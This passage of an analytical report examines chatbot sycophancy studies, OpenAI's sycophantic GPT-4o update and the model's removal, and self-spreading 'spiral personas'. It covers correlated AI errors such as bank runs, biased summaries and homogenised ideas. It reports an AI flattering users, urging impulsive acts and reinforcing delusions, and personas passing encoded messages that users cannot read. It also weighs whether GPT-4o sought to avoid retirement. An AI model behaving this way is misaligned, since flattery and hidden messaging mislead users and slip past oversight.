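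Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

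In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin replies that these results show only that talking to a sycophantic chatbot makes people surer of themselves than talking to a critical one does. They don't show whether sycophantic chatbots harm their users. In one experiment, the critical model was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people have a friend who reacts like that. Without the chatbot, a user might talk to a spouse who takes their side even more eagerly, or might brood alone.

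Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point difference could therefore come entirely from the flattering model raising people's opinion of their own conduct, or entirely from the critical model lowering it. The human judgements in the first part came from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who have no friendship to protect, so those judgements don't show whether a chatbot flatters people more than their friends do.

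Tappin shows that the choice of comparison matters for other outcomes too. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after either conversation, but not after the other two activities. The chatbot therefore seems to help someone who would otherwise watch videos, but offers no added benefit to someone who would otherwise talk to a stranger. The experiment didn't compare it with spending time with friends. In another trial, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, which may itself make symptoms worse.

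Tappin is right that the effect of *adopting* chatbots depends on what they replace. But companies also have to decide which version of a chatbot to release. Most users will talk to it either way, so the relevant baseline is the version they would otherwise get. For example, users of GPT-4o before and after the update that made it more sycophantic differed mainly in which version they talked to. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are more useful for deciding which version to release, although a company would choose between degrees of flattery rather than between flattery and condemnation.

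As more people use chatbots, the alternatives to them can also change. Tappin points out that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot. A study that compares one person's chatbot use with their present alternatives would not detect this loss, because the comparison group has already experienced it.

### How many people a test would need

Suppose that a company wants to know whether a new version raises the weekly rate of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. Among 1.2 billion users, that would mean 84,000 more people each week. The company assigns users at random to the old or the new version. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of users needed in each group is

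n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.00077, n is about 2.35 million people per group, or 4.7 million in total. Even then, the company would compare about 1,650 cases in one group with 1,810 in the other.

The British persuasion experiment, with 76,977 participants, would have had no realistic chance of finding such a rise. If the researchers had split the participants evenly, they would have expected 27 cases in one half and 30 in the other, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7. Facebook's voting experiment included 61 million users, but only 600,000 of them saw no reminder, so it would have had about a 53% chance of finding the rise.

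Larger effects are much easier to detect. A study would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%. Independent researchers could also recruit people at high risk. If 5% of participants would ordinarily have an episode during the study, detecting a rise to 5.5% would take about 31,000 people in each group. However, the result might not apply to people at lower risk, and it would be hard to justify giving vulnerable people a chatbot that the researchers suspected could make them ill.

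In practice, only a large provider can run a randomised test for a small rise in a rare harm across the general population, because it already has the users and can give them different versions of its chatbot. But it can't easily keep a random group from using any chatbot, and so could learn only whether one version is worse than another, not whether people would be better off without chatbots.

A provider also sees only what users type. If people confided more in the new version, psychosis would appear to rise even if it hadn't. If someone went into hospital and stopped using the app, the case might never appear. The Facebook study avoided similar problems by using public voting records, but health records are far more sensitive, and users would have good reason to refuse access to them.

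### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. For example, an older mother is much more likely to have a child with Down's syndrome, but younger mothers have so many more babies that a large share of affected children are theirs.

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users are highly vulnerable, and that using it gives each of them an extra one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm. This would produce 12,000 cases. If everyone else has an extra one-in-50,000 chance, there would be about 24,000 more cases among them, and safeguards that protected every vulnerable user would prevent only a third of the harm. But if the extra risk for everyone else were one in a million, there would be about 1,200 cases among them, and the same safeguards would prevent nine tenths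 of the harm.

Rose's point therefore applies when a chatbot raises almost everyone's risk at least slightly. This is plausible for sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found effects after accounting for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. However, they measured how willing people were to apologise, and a mild effect on most people's willingness to apologise doesn't imply that most people run a small risk of becoming delusional, since some may run no such risk.

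The evidence on psychosis is harder to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. Only 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. These people chose to come forward, so they may not be typical. According to Dolan, 61% of the cases in the American medical records involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.

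Both studies suggest that many cases occur among people with no known history of psychosis, but those people weren't necessarily at low risk. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, and some of these patients may have been predisposed to it or already becoming ill when they began talking to the chatbot. The cases may still be concentrated in a small vulnerable group whose members can't be identified in advance.

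Either way, an operator can't protect these users by asking who has a diagnosis, because many don't have one yet. It can look for warning signs within the conversation, or train the model not to confirm anyone's delusions. The second approach would protect even people whom nobody had identified as vulnerable, and it would make no difference to most users, who never ask a chatbot, for instance, whether the intelligence services are following them.

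## What happened with GPT-4o and its users?

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more likely to endorse whatever its users felt or believed. The company withdrew the change within days, but many people had become attached to the model, and some later campaigned to keep it. Others believed that their chatbot had become conscious, and they posted its writings online and spread prompts that produced similar characters for other people. OpenAI had not planned the attachment, the campaign or the spread of these prompts.

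### How an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, and is liked by users.

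The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

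An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user wants to put his savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

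The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 doesn't change that, and a second increase of the same size would also be harmless alone. But the two together raise w to 0.4, and training then rewards flattery.

The updated model did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

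### Why testing missed it

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered malicious use and answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

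The user trial was badly suited to detecting flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, user approval. If training on approval has made a model flatter people, another measure of approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. The expert testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on what users liked.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt late that night, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so many of them could have received the sycophantic version. The company had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

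In its account, OpenAI doesn't compare what users did before, during and after the update, or estimate how many were harmed. It says it will now test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when trial results look good.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o, restores it and removes it again

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal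 (ITPro, *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move creative work to a new one and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since given newer models more personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

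Users disputed what the 0.1% figure meant. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* quotes the objection that GPT-4o was no longer the default and was available only to people who paid. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Even so, the great majority of subscribers used other models, either by preference or because they never changed the default.

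Supporters of GPT-4o kept campaigning to save it after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. In October 2026, one supporter asked OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that people could run it themselves. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest version there on 23 October. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the small trade blog Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the remaining versions.

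### Spiral personas

While OpenAI was dealing with sycophancy, some GPT-4o users believed that their model's persona (the character it adopts and sustains in conversation) had become self-aware. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez calls these characters "spiral personas" because they wrote obsessively about spirals and recursion as symbols of consciousness and AI unity.

Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. A typical user had an ordinary account, sometimes a dormant one, then reported having "awakened" an AI. Soon afterwards, the user introduced the AI's persona on forums about AI sentience by posting a long manifesto the persona had written. The user's earlier interests faded from the account, and the persona wrote more and more of the posts. Users called a user and their persona a "dyad", and many of these relationships became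 romantic.

The pair then usually began a project. Many spread "seeds", prompts meant to evoke similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. Others wrote "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it later or on another company's model. Users also founded forums and websites and campaigned for AI rights, and different pairs made fairly similar demands. Some users copied messages back and forth so that two personas could converse. In one case, the personas switched to an encoding that people can't read at a glance, so the users may not have known what they were passing on.

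Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, so the main suspected cause is an update of 27 March. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past conversations on 10 April, slightly too late to have started the rise, although users said that it contributed. The sycophantic update of 24 April also came too late. Lopez dates it to 28 April, but that is when OpenAI began to withdraw it.

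The strongest risk factors appeared to be use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to affect the risk. Lopez states that most cases did not involve psychosis, and that their effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Most cases still seemed harmful to Lopez, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of their own importance.

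These observations show that the pattern existed, but not how common it was. People who keep a persona private don't appear in the sample, and nobody knows how many users had one. There was also no control group, so even if half of the affected users smoked a lot of cannabis, this would mean little without knowing how many unaffected members of the same forums did. Lopez also regards certain alchemical symbols as a reliable sign of a spiral persona, and any cases found by searching for them will resemble one another more than a random sample would.

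The evidence about timing has similar weaknesses. Users often reported an awakening only some time after it happened, and may have misremembered the date. Most cases began with GPT-4o, but this is unsurprising if the model answered 65% of ChatGPT queries, as an estimate cited by Lopez suggests. More tellingly, GPT-4o seemed to be almost the only model that produced these personas without a user trying to evoke them.

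### Predictions from parasitology

Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it depends on a user, harms that user and tends to produce more such personas. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what would follow if the comparison to parasites were correct. He argues that the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Even a persona that expresses only kindness might therefore be unsafe, because the text that evokes it could spread at users' expense.

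In biology, a parasite that needs prolonged contact with its host tends to do less harm, because it can't spread if the host dies too soon. One that spreads through contaminated soil or water can do more harm and still reach new hosts. By analogy, Douglas expects a persona in a long private relationship to become fairly benign. A persona whose user posts constantly could become more harmful, since the user only has to function long enough to post. Text that spreads through the training data of future models could be the most harmful, because its spread no longer depends on the user once it is online.

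He makes four predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Distinct variants will develop for different ways of spreading | In 2025, many pairs combined several ways of spreading, which counts against the prediction if it continues |
| Behaviour that helps a persona spread, such as advocating AI rights, will persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols will change | Lopez saw the same behaviour on several models in 2025, before the prediction |
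| If companies suppress these personas, subtler ones will appear within months | Lopez saw encoded messages in 2025, but not as a response to suppression |
| Very mild cases will become more common and severe ones will continue, with fewer in between | None, because it would require a representative sample of cases |

Douglas chose late 2026 as the time to judge the first prediction. He wrote that if the personas still looked as uniform then, this would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of any of the four predictions. The observations from 2025 can't serve as a check, because Douglas already knew about them when he made the predictions.

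A commenter on Douglas's post thinks that new cases stopped forming at scale when GPT-4o disappeared. If so, companies have had little to suppress, and the text has had few opportunities to evolve. Douglas anticipated this possibility and accepts that parasitology would then be little help in predicting what happens. But the commenter's view is also an impression. Surveying the same forums again with the same method would be an easy way to test it.

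### What the #Keep4o posts contain

There is better evidence on the protest against GPT-4o's removal than on the spiral personas. Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded each one. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6% did both. One user called losing GPT-4o a huge blow to a creative business. Another mourned a character called Rui, who the user believed could not exist on any other model.

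Lai also examined why private disappointment became public protest, using software to search the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for words about rights, such as "consent" and "democracy". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of those that didn't. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive phrases, such as "forced", the figure was 51.6%. Words of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that OpenAI's removal of the choice turned grief and frustration into demands about rights.

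The link may be partly an artefact of the word lists. Lai says the lists were mutually exclusive, but the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of rights language, so one phrase might count as both. The software also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers thought mentioned a loss of choice, leaving the rest in the comparison group.

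The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People who use a protest hashtag are also unlikely to represent everyone who lost access to the model, and may exaggerate their feelings for an audience. Lai acknowledges both problems. The study is good evidence of what the most vocal users said they had lost, but it can't show how many other ChatGPT users felt the same.

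### Why users mobilised

GPT-4o might have had a goal and used people to pursue it. Lopez considers this possibility because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and some were upset because others seemed to have stolen their insights. The campaign that restored GPT-4o would fit a goal of avoiding retirement.

However, all these people were talking to copies of the same model, which would tend to take many conversations in the same direction whether or not it had a goal. Some personas also opposed spiralism. Lopez thinks these personas were mirroring their users, as one would expect from sycophancy. Intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense requires planning, and public posts can't show whether the model planned any of this. Lopez doesn't rule out a deliberate attempt to gain power, but thinks the harmful pattern most likely emerged without malice on the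 personas' part.

Selection could produce much the same result without any goal. Most seeds presumably fail, but people copy the ones that work, so these become more common. A simple model shows how this might combine with GPT-4o's own tendencies. Suppose the model produces 1,000 new personas a week without any prompting, and each persona leads to an average of 0.8 more the following week, through seeds that its user posts. The number of new personas, n, then settles where

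n = 1,000 + 0.8n, which gives n = 5,000 a week.

If OpenAI withdraws the model and the supply of 1,000 stops, the weekly number falls by a fifth each week, to about 540 after ten weeks. If each persona instead led to 1.2 others, the number would keep growing even without GPT-4o.

Lopez noticed that the phenomenon subsided in August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model, and did not mention a full revival when the model returned for subscribers. This fits the idea that seeds amplify what the model produces but can't sustain it alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because users may have moved to private groups, and seeds may work less well on other models.

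Users' own beliefs probably explain more of their behavior than the comparison with parasites suggests. A commenter on Lopez's post points out that if people think they have met a sentient being in danger, posting on its behalf is ordinary altruism. Describing them only as carriers of a text would be like explaining Christianity as a book that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replies that the personas also persuaded users to see themselves as special, and that a harmful relationship can be voluntary.

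The two accounts are compatible, because altruism explains why someone would help a persona they believed to be conscious, and the model's influence may explain why they believed it. That influence should be judged against what these users would have believed if the chatbot had never claimed to be awake. Some had used a seed to elicit such a claim, but others apparently had not.

A simpler explanation accounts for much of the #Keep4o movement. People had paid for a service and built work or daily habits around it, and the company withdrew the part they liked best without warning. Lai notes that users protested in similar ways when social media companies changed their feeds or data practices, and no chatbot could have asked them to. The GPT-4o protest was unusual mainly for its expressions of grief, though many users of the companion app Replika also felt that a partner had died when it removed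 erotic role-play in 2023.

### Which effects were harmful?

The April update harmed users in at least one sense, which is a process harm, because it exposed them to flattery and emotional reinforcement that OpenAI considered unacceptable. The evidence for this is strong because it includes OpenAI's own admission. It is less certain whether the update led users to make worse decisions. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make this plausible, but they did not test this version of GPT-4o and lacked a neutral comparison.

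Spiral personas probably harmed some users by reinforcing false beliefs and crowding out other interests. The evidence is anecdotal, and in many cases Lopez found it hard to tell whether a user was deluded. Advocating AI rights or spending evenings on an eccentric hobby isn't harmful in itself, and an outsider can't easily tell from someone's posts whether they are an enthusiast or their life is deteriorating.

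GPT-4o's removal also hurt people. In Lai's sample, some users wrote that the model had eased their anxiety or depression and that losing it was traumatic. These accounts are self-reported, but OpenAI accepted that the loss would be frustrating. An operator whose model has encouraged unhealthy attachment may therefore hurt some users by keeping it and others by withdrawing it. Lai suggests softening the loss with archives, continued optional access or a way to carry parts of the relationship over to another model. If the persona feeds a user's delusion, carrying it over could also preserve the harm.

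### How much coordination arose?

GPT-4o didn't choose who would take part in either movement or when. Some personas came close to directing their users by proposing projects and writing most of the posts, but the users could stop, and many did. Lopez reports that users most often lost faith in a persona after it told too blatant a lie.

Users became much less isolated from one another than a typical chatbot audience. They founded forums, exchanged seeds and adopted a common vocabulary, so people who had started with separate private conversations were soon influencing one another. The chatbot's separate answers could not have produced this much coordination alone.

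In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts at once, which gave thousands of people the same grievance on the same day. The hashtag gave them a place to gather. Altman was an obvious person to address, and 39% of the replies in Lai's sample went to him. More than half of the accounts posted only once, so the protest required little commitment from most participants. This was a threshold effect, since one complaint would have achieved nothing, but many in the same week helped reverse OpenAI's decision. The same kind of pressure failed in 2026, when users protested again and OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

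Neither movement is known to have carried out a plan that required several people to fill different roles. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, but Lopez found them silly and unrealistic. Most of what these users did together only required many people to post similar things, which they could do without a leader or secrecy.

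## What happens when many people get the same advice?

GPT-4o's users protested together because OpenAI had taken the model away from all of them on the same day. A chatbot can also lead many people to act alike by giving them the same wrong answer, even if they never meet and nobody wanted to persuade them of anything. Statisticians call mistakes correlated when they tend to occur together. Such mistakes can cause harm that the same number of scattered mistakes would not.

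Suppose a bank fails if 10% of its depositors withdraw their money in one day. Normally 2% do. One morning, 30% of depositors ask the same AI assistant whether the bank is safe. It wrongly answers that the bank is in trouble, and half of those who asked, or 15% of all depositors, withdraw their money. If 2% of the others also withdraw as usual, the total is about 17%, and the bank fails.

Now suppose the assistant gives this wrong answer to one person in a thousand, independently of what it tells anyone else. Of the 300,000 who ask, about 300 get a false alarm and 150 act on it. Withdrawals stay close to 2%, so the bank is barely affected.

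The shared mistake can be just as rare as the scattered ones. If depositors asked every day and the assistant misled all of them on one day in a thousand, each person would still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong answer on any given day, and the average number of needless withdrawals would be the same. Only the timing would differ, with nearly 150,000 withdrawals on one day instead of about 150 every day.

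Correlation matters so much here because a bank run is a threshold harm, which occurs only when enough people act. If the assistant instead gave wrong advice about a medicine's dose, and each person who followed it fell ill, the average number of patients would be the same whether or not the mistakes were correlated. Correlated mistakes might even be easier to trace, because many similar patients would arrive at once.

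An AI assistant's false warning that a bank is failing can also come true if enough depositors act on it. Even a depositor who doubts the warning has a good reason to withdraw before others do if they know that many others have received it, so more people may withdraw their money than believe the warning.

### How many people must share the mistake?

The bank example relies on several assumptions, and changing one of them can save the bank.

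| Situation | Share who withdraw | Does the bank fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% ask one assistant, which misleads all of them | 16.7% | Yes |
| 10% ask each of three assistants, and one misleads its users | 6.9% | No |
| 10% ask each of three assistants, and two mislead their users | 11.8% | Yes |
| 3% ask one assistant, which misleads all of them | 3.5% | No |

Competition between assistants helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If three assistants each independently misled their users on one day in a thousand, at least two would do so on the same day about once in 900 years. But developers train models on much of the same text, and assistants may rely on the same news reports, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek et al., 2026) cites research that found similar answers to creative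 prompts even across different models.

A bigger obstacle is probably that few people ask a chatbot about their bank on an ordinary day, so something has to prompt many of them to ask at once, such as an ambiguous news story. A shared mistake may also be most likely then, because the assistant has to interpret the same ambiguous story for everyone. Answers also vary, because users word their questions differently and a model can give different answers to the same question. If only 40% of the answers contained a warning, about 8% of depositors would withdraw and the bank would survive.

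Correlated mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) gives the example of a recruiting model that reproduces the same distortion at every employer that uses it. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use one model, and it gives the same result for an applicant each time, all five will reject one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites work showing that it can produce systematically correlated errors in practice.

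### One changed instruction

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. In July, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*).

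People noticed both changes to Grok quickly because the posts were public and either offensive or clearly off topic. A slight change to private answers about banks or elections could go unnoticed for much longer. The incidents are good evidence that one edit can change many answers at once, but they don't show that those answers changed what many readers believed.

### A slant that nobody asked for

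Shu and colleagues studied a much subtler slant in an experiment with 1,912 Americans, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026. Participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two other groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

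Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The deliberately liberal summaries raised the average to 3.67, and the deliberately conservative ones lowered it to 3.36. The unrequested slant in the default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant. GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way.

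However, the main result is fragile. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect. Real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a difference this small could also be partly due to chance.

The comparison with Wikipedia also can't show which source was closer to neutral. And it doesn't compare a shared source with a variety of sources, because everyone who looks up an event on Wikipedia reads the same article too.

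In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the study's senior author calls the effects modest but suggests they "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts. This is possible, but the experiment measured opinions immediately after reading, and a tenth summary with the same slant might add much less than the first.

Biased writing assistants had a larger effect in two experiments published in *Science Advances*, also in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, over 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. If a participant typed "In my view", the tool might suggest finishing the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the US constitution. People who saw such suggestions ended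 up almost half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. About three quarters of the participants with the tool nevertheless called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

People who accepted none of the tool's suggestions also moved towards its position, according to Science News. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that the team warned people about the bias both before and after the task, but their attitudes still shifted.

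Because the researchers chose the bias, these experiments show how susceptible people are to a slanted assistant, but not how slanted ordinary assistants are. In the history experiment, the shift was only a tenth of a point when the slant came from GPT-4o's default behaviour.

Even a shift that small could matter if everyone shared it and a decision depended on a majority. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is split 50–50, moving everyone by 0.14 standard deviations makes the split roughly 56–44. Naaman similarly says that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But the 56–44 estimate assumes that everyone reads the slanted text, that nothing pushes them the other way, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that an opinion about strikes is equivalent to a vote.

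Purchases may be easier to sway than political opinions. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes an experiment in which some people read product reviews and others read a language model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The stakes were low, and people may be more careful with their own money. The researchers also tested 18 ways to reduce the models' failings, but none worked for every model and situation.

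### Do writing and ideas become more alike?

People who take suggestions from the same model may also produce more similar work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found that ideas people developed with AI were slightly more creative than unaided ones (by 0.27 standard deviations) but much less varied (by 0.86). The second figure comes from only six experiments, and it falls to 0.66 without the most extreme one.

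*AI and jobs* (2025) describes a case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy did not overlap with another idea, while none of the human ideas overlapped. It also cites a study of 52,000 players on a chess site. Those who used AI to analyse their games played better, but players on the site converged on similar openings.

Nguyen and colleagues examined how variety changes as more people in a group use the same model. One task was to suggest why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People proposed that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a huge cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. The model's answers included a drifting sheet of dark matter, a drifting sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

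The researchers measure diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the model, both answers come from users with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and exactly one does with probability 2x(1 − x). The diversity of the whole group is therefore

D = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two unaided answers, A between two answers written with AI, and M between one of each. Take H = 0.6, A = 0.3 and M = 0.6 as invented values. If half the group uses the model, D is 0.525, a loss of one eighth. If everyone does, D is 0.3, a loss of half. Most of the loss comes late, so a study of a population in which many people still work unaided could make the problem look small.

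In the experiments, quality rose and diversity generally fell as more people used a single model, and diversity fell fastest when they copied its answers. More diversity remained when the model supplied ideas and people wrote the final version. On the hypothesis tasks, such as the one about the stars, this arrangement produced more variety than people working alone. Using five models with a range of personas also helped in most cases. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) similarly found that plot ideas from ten personas could keep people's stories as varied as unaided ones. Operators could therefore reduce the sameness by not giving every user the same default.

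These experiments assign people to use AI in a fixed way, and Nguyen and colleagues simulated rising adoption by mixing answers from different groups. It is less clear that people's ideas converge when they decide for themselves how to use AI. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that contestants submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of the programs contain a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

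The text of the programs became more alike in other ways too, especially in the names of variables and routine steps such as loading data. But Burtch found no such trend in the contestants' overall approaches to the problems. He suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. A contestant who asks for a particular algorithm without mentioning a seed will probably get the model's usual seed.

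*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a compatible finding, based on 880,000 texts, that language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

The Kaggle result may not apply elsewhere, because Kaggle contestants win by finding something their rivals have missed. In competitions with more signs of AI use, approaches were also slightly more alike on one of Burtch's two measures. He expects that approaches could converge where users let the model choose the method, which they may do more often as they come to trust it.

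Similar variable names are harmless in themselves, but a shared default becomes dangerous when it has a flaw. If a model usually recommends a software library with a security hole, for example, everyone who accepts the recommendation has the same hole. Burtch argues that audits should therefore consider both whether a suggestion is sound for one person and what happens if many people adopt it.

### Herding in finance

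Traders and banks can also make the same decision at the same time, which financial authorities call herding. In a 2024 report quoted by Investment Executive, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that common AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. This could deepen a crisis if many firms tried to sell the same assets or cut lending together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* similarly describes how more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and then react alike under stress.

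Both describe what could happen. So far, authorities have observed that financial firms are adopting AI and relying on a few critical suppliers. No regulator appears to have attributed a bank run or market crash to shared AI advice. This is weak evidence against herding, because the Financial Stability Board (2025) also found that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage and had gaps in its data.

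The Bank of England is running simulations and analysing scenarios, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is also working with other countries to study herding by AI agents in trading. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, rejects a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank has taken a "wait and see" approach. Simulations can show how herding might start, but their results depend on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

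Markets have a protection against herding that a bank in a run lacks. If a shared mistake leads many investors to sell a sound company's shares, the price falls, and anyone who consulted a different model, or none, can profit by buying them. A depositor has no comparable reason to put money into a bank that others are leaving. In a severe crisis, however, investors who recognise the bargain may not have the cash to buy it.

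### When sharing advice prevents harm

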